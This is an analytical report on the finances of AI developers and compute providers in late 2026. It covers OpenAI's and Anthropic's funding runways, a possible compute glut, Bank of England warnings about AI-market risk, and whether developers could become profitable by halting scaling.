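A developer with large losses can last longer without new funding than a neocloud, but it has less control over its future. OpenAI has raised about $102 billion since March, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Subtracting its operating losses in the second and third quarters would leave about $81 billion, enough to cover almost two years of losses at the third-quarter rate. If its losses don't shrink, it will have to raise more before then. Shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI shareholder, fell 14% in one day in late November. SoftBank had already paid up to 9.75% interest on bonds in September, so it may find it harder to invest more in OpenAI.

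A glut would benefit companies that have cash and few fixed contracts. Suppose the stock of compute grows as in the flat-spending example, while customers' total spending on compute stays flat. There would be 87% more compute to rent after the first year, so average rents would have to fall by about 46% to keep all the chips in use. Anthropic could then cancel its $37 billion a year of SpaceX capacity and rent the same amount elsewhere for about $20 billion, but its Broadcom leases would cost as much as before.

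Microsoft, Google and Meta could also buy chips or whole data centers from failed owners, though they may not want every site. The investment firm KKR avoids remote data centers because it worries they would be hard to reuse after their leases end. But nobody could buy compute cheaply in autumn 2026, because demand for chips still exceeded supply.

### Losses for lenders and the wider economy

The Bank of England warned about AI markets in July, September and November 2026. Its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence so far that AI companies' borrowing was making it harder for other companies or governments to borrow. According to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026), the Bank estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce UK output by up to 2.2 percentage points.

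In September, the Bank of England said AI shares could fall further than they had in July, when the losses didn't spread to core financial markets (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*). By late November, share prices had dropped a long way, but the Bank still considered them "stretched". It thought stress in one part of AI financing was increasingly likely to spread to others (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

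EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that the Bank's $4 trillion estimate of hyperscalers' exposure is not an estimate of losses. Many of the commitments it includes pay for equipment or services that the companies could still use.

Losses on the riskiest public debt would be modest for the financial system. Low-rated AI borrowers issued $88 billion of this debt in the first nine months of 2026. If half of it defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of the defaulted amount, they would lose about $26 billion. Losses on private loans and bank loans would add to this, but nobody has published a complete count of those loans. Some insurers had reached or nearly reached their limits for data-center risk months earlier, so the losses would be spread among several kinds of lender.

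Shareholders can lose far more. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost over $4 trillion of market value in a single week in November, though they later recovered some of it. The Bank's November report said that some hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing. In a worse fall, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover losses on shares, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no connection to AI.

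As of late November, the spillover had been limited, and the Bank considered the UK financial system resilient. It proposed lower capital requirements for UK lenders, which would free about £100 billion for new loans.

### Whether a developer could become profitable by not scaling

A developer that can't raise money for larger models might try to support itself with revenue from its existing ones. Xie Siyuan, quoted by 吕, claims that the leading developers would then quickly become profitable. The third-quarter results for 2026 allow a rough test of this claim.

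| Case | Anthropic's quarterly operating result | OpenAI's quarterly operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter as reported | -$0.6 billion | -$10.9 billion |
| Same quarter without R&D compute | About $6.0 billion | About -$4.7 billion |
| Later sales rate, with R&D compute unchanged | About $0.6 billion | -$8.4 billion at best |

The second row assumes that R&D, including internal use, takes 66% of Anthropic's compute spending and half of OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's compute spending totals $12.5 billion. The last row uses Anthropic's October run rate and OpenAI's September run rate. In that row, Anthropic's other costs grow with sales but all of OpenAI's costs stay constant, which makes OpenAI look better. OpenAI's results also exclude stock awards, which Anthropic's include.

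Xie's claim therefore holds for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic could become profitable just by keeping its R&D compute at the third-quarter level. OpenAI would lose money even with no R&D compute, so to become profitable it would also have to cut staff, marketing or free use of ChatGPT.

Existing contracts make it hard even for Anthropic to stop. It owes about $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, or $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with a third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion. At October's sales rate, those payments would cause a large loss even if Anthropic trained no new models. It would have to keep growing, cancel the SpaceX agreements or rent out the capacity it didn't need, probably at low prices.

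A funding shortage might make several developers stop scaling at the same time, which they are unlikely to do voluntarily. But Google and Meta could still use their advertising profits to train larger models, and customers would compare those with Anthropic's older ones. If Anthropic had to cut its prices by about 35% to keep the same usage, the $6 billion quarterly profit would disappear.
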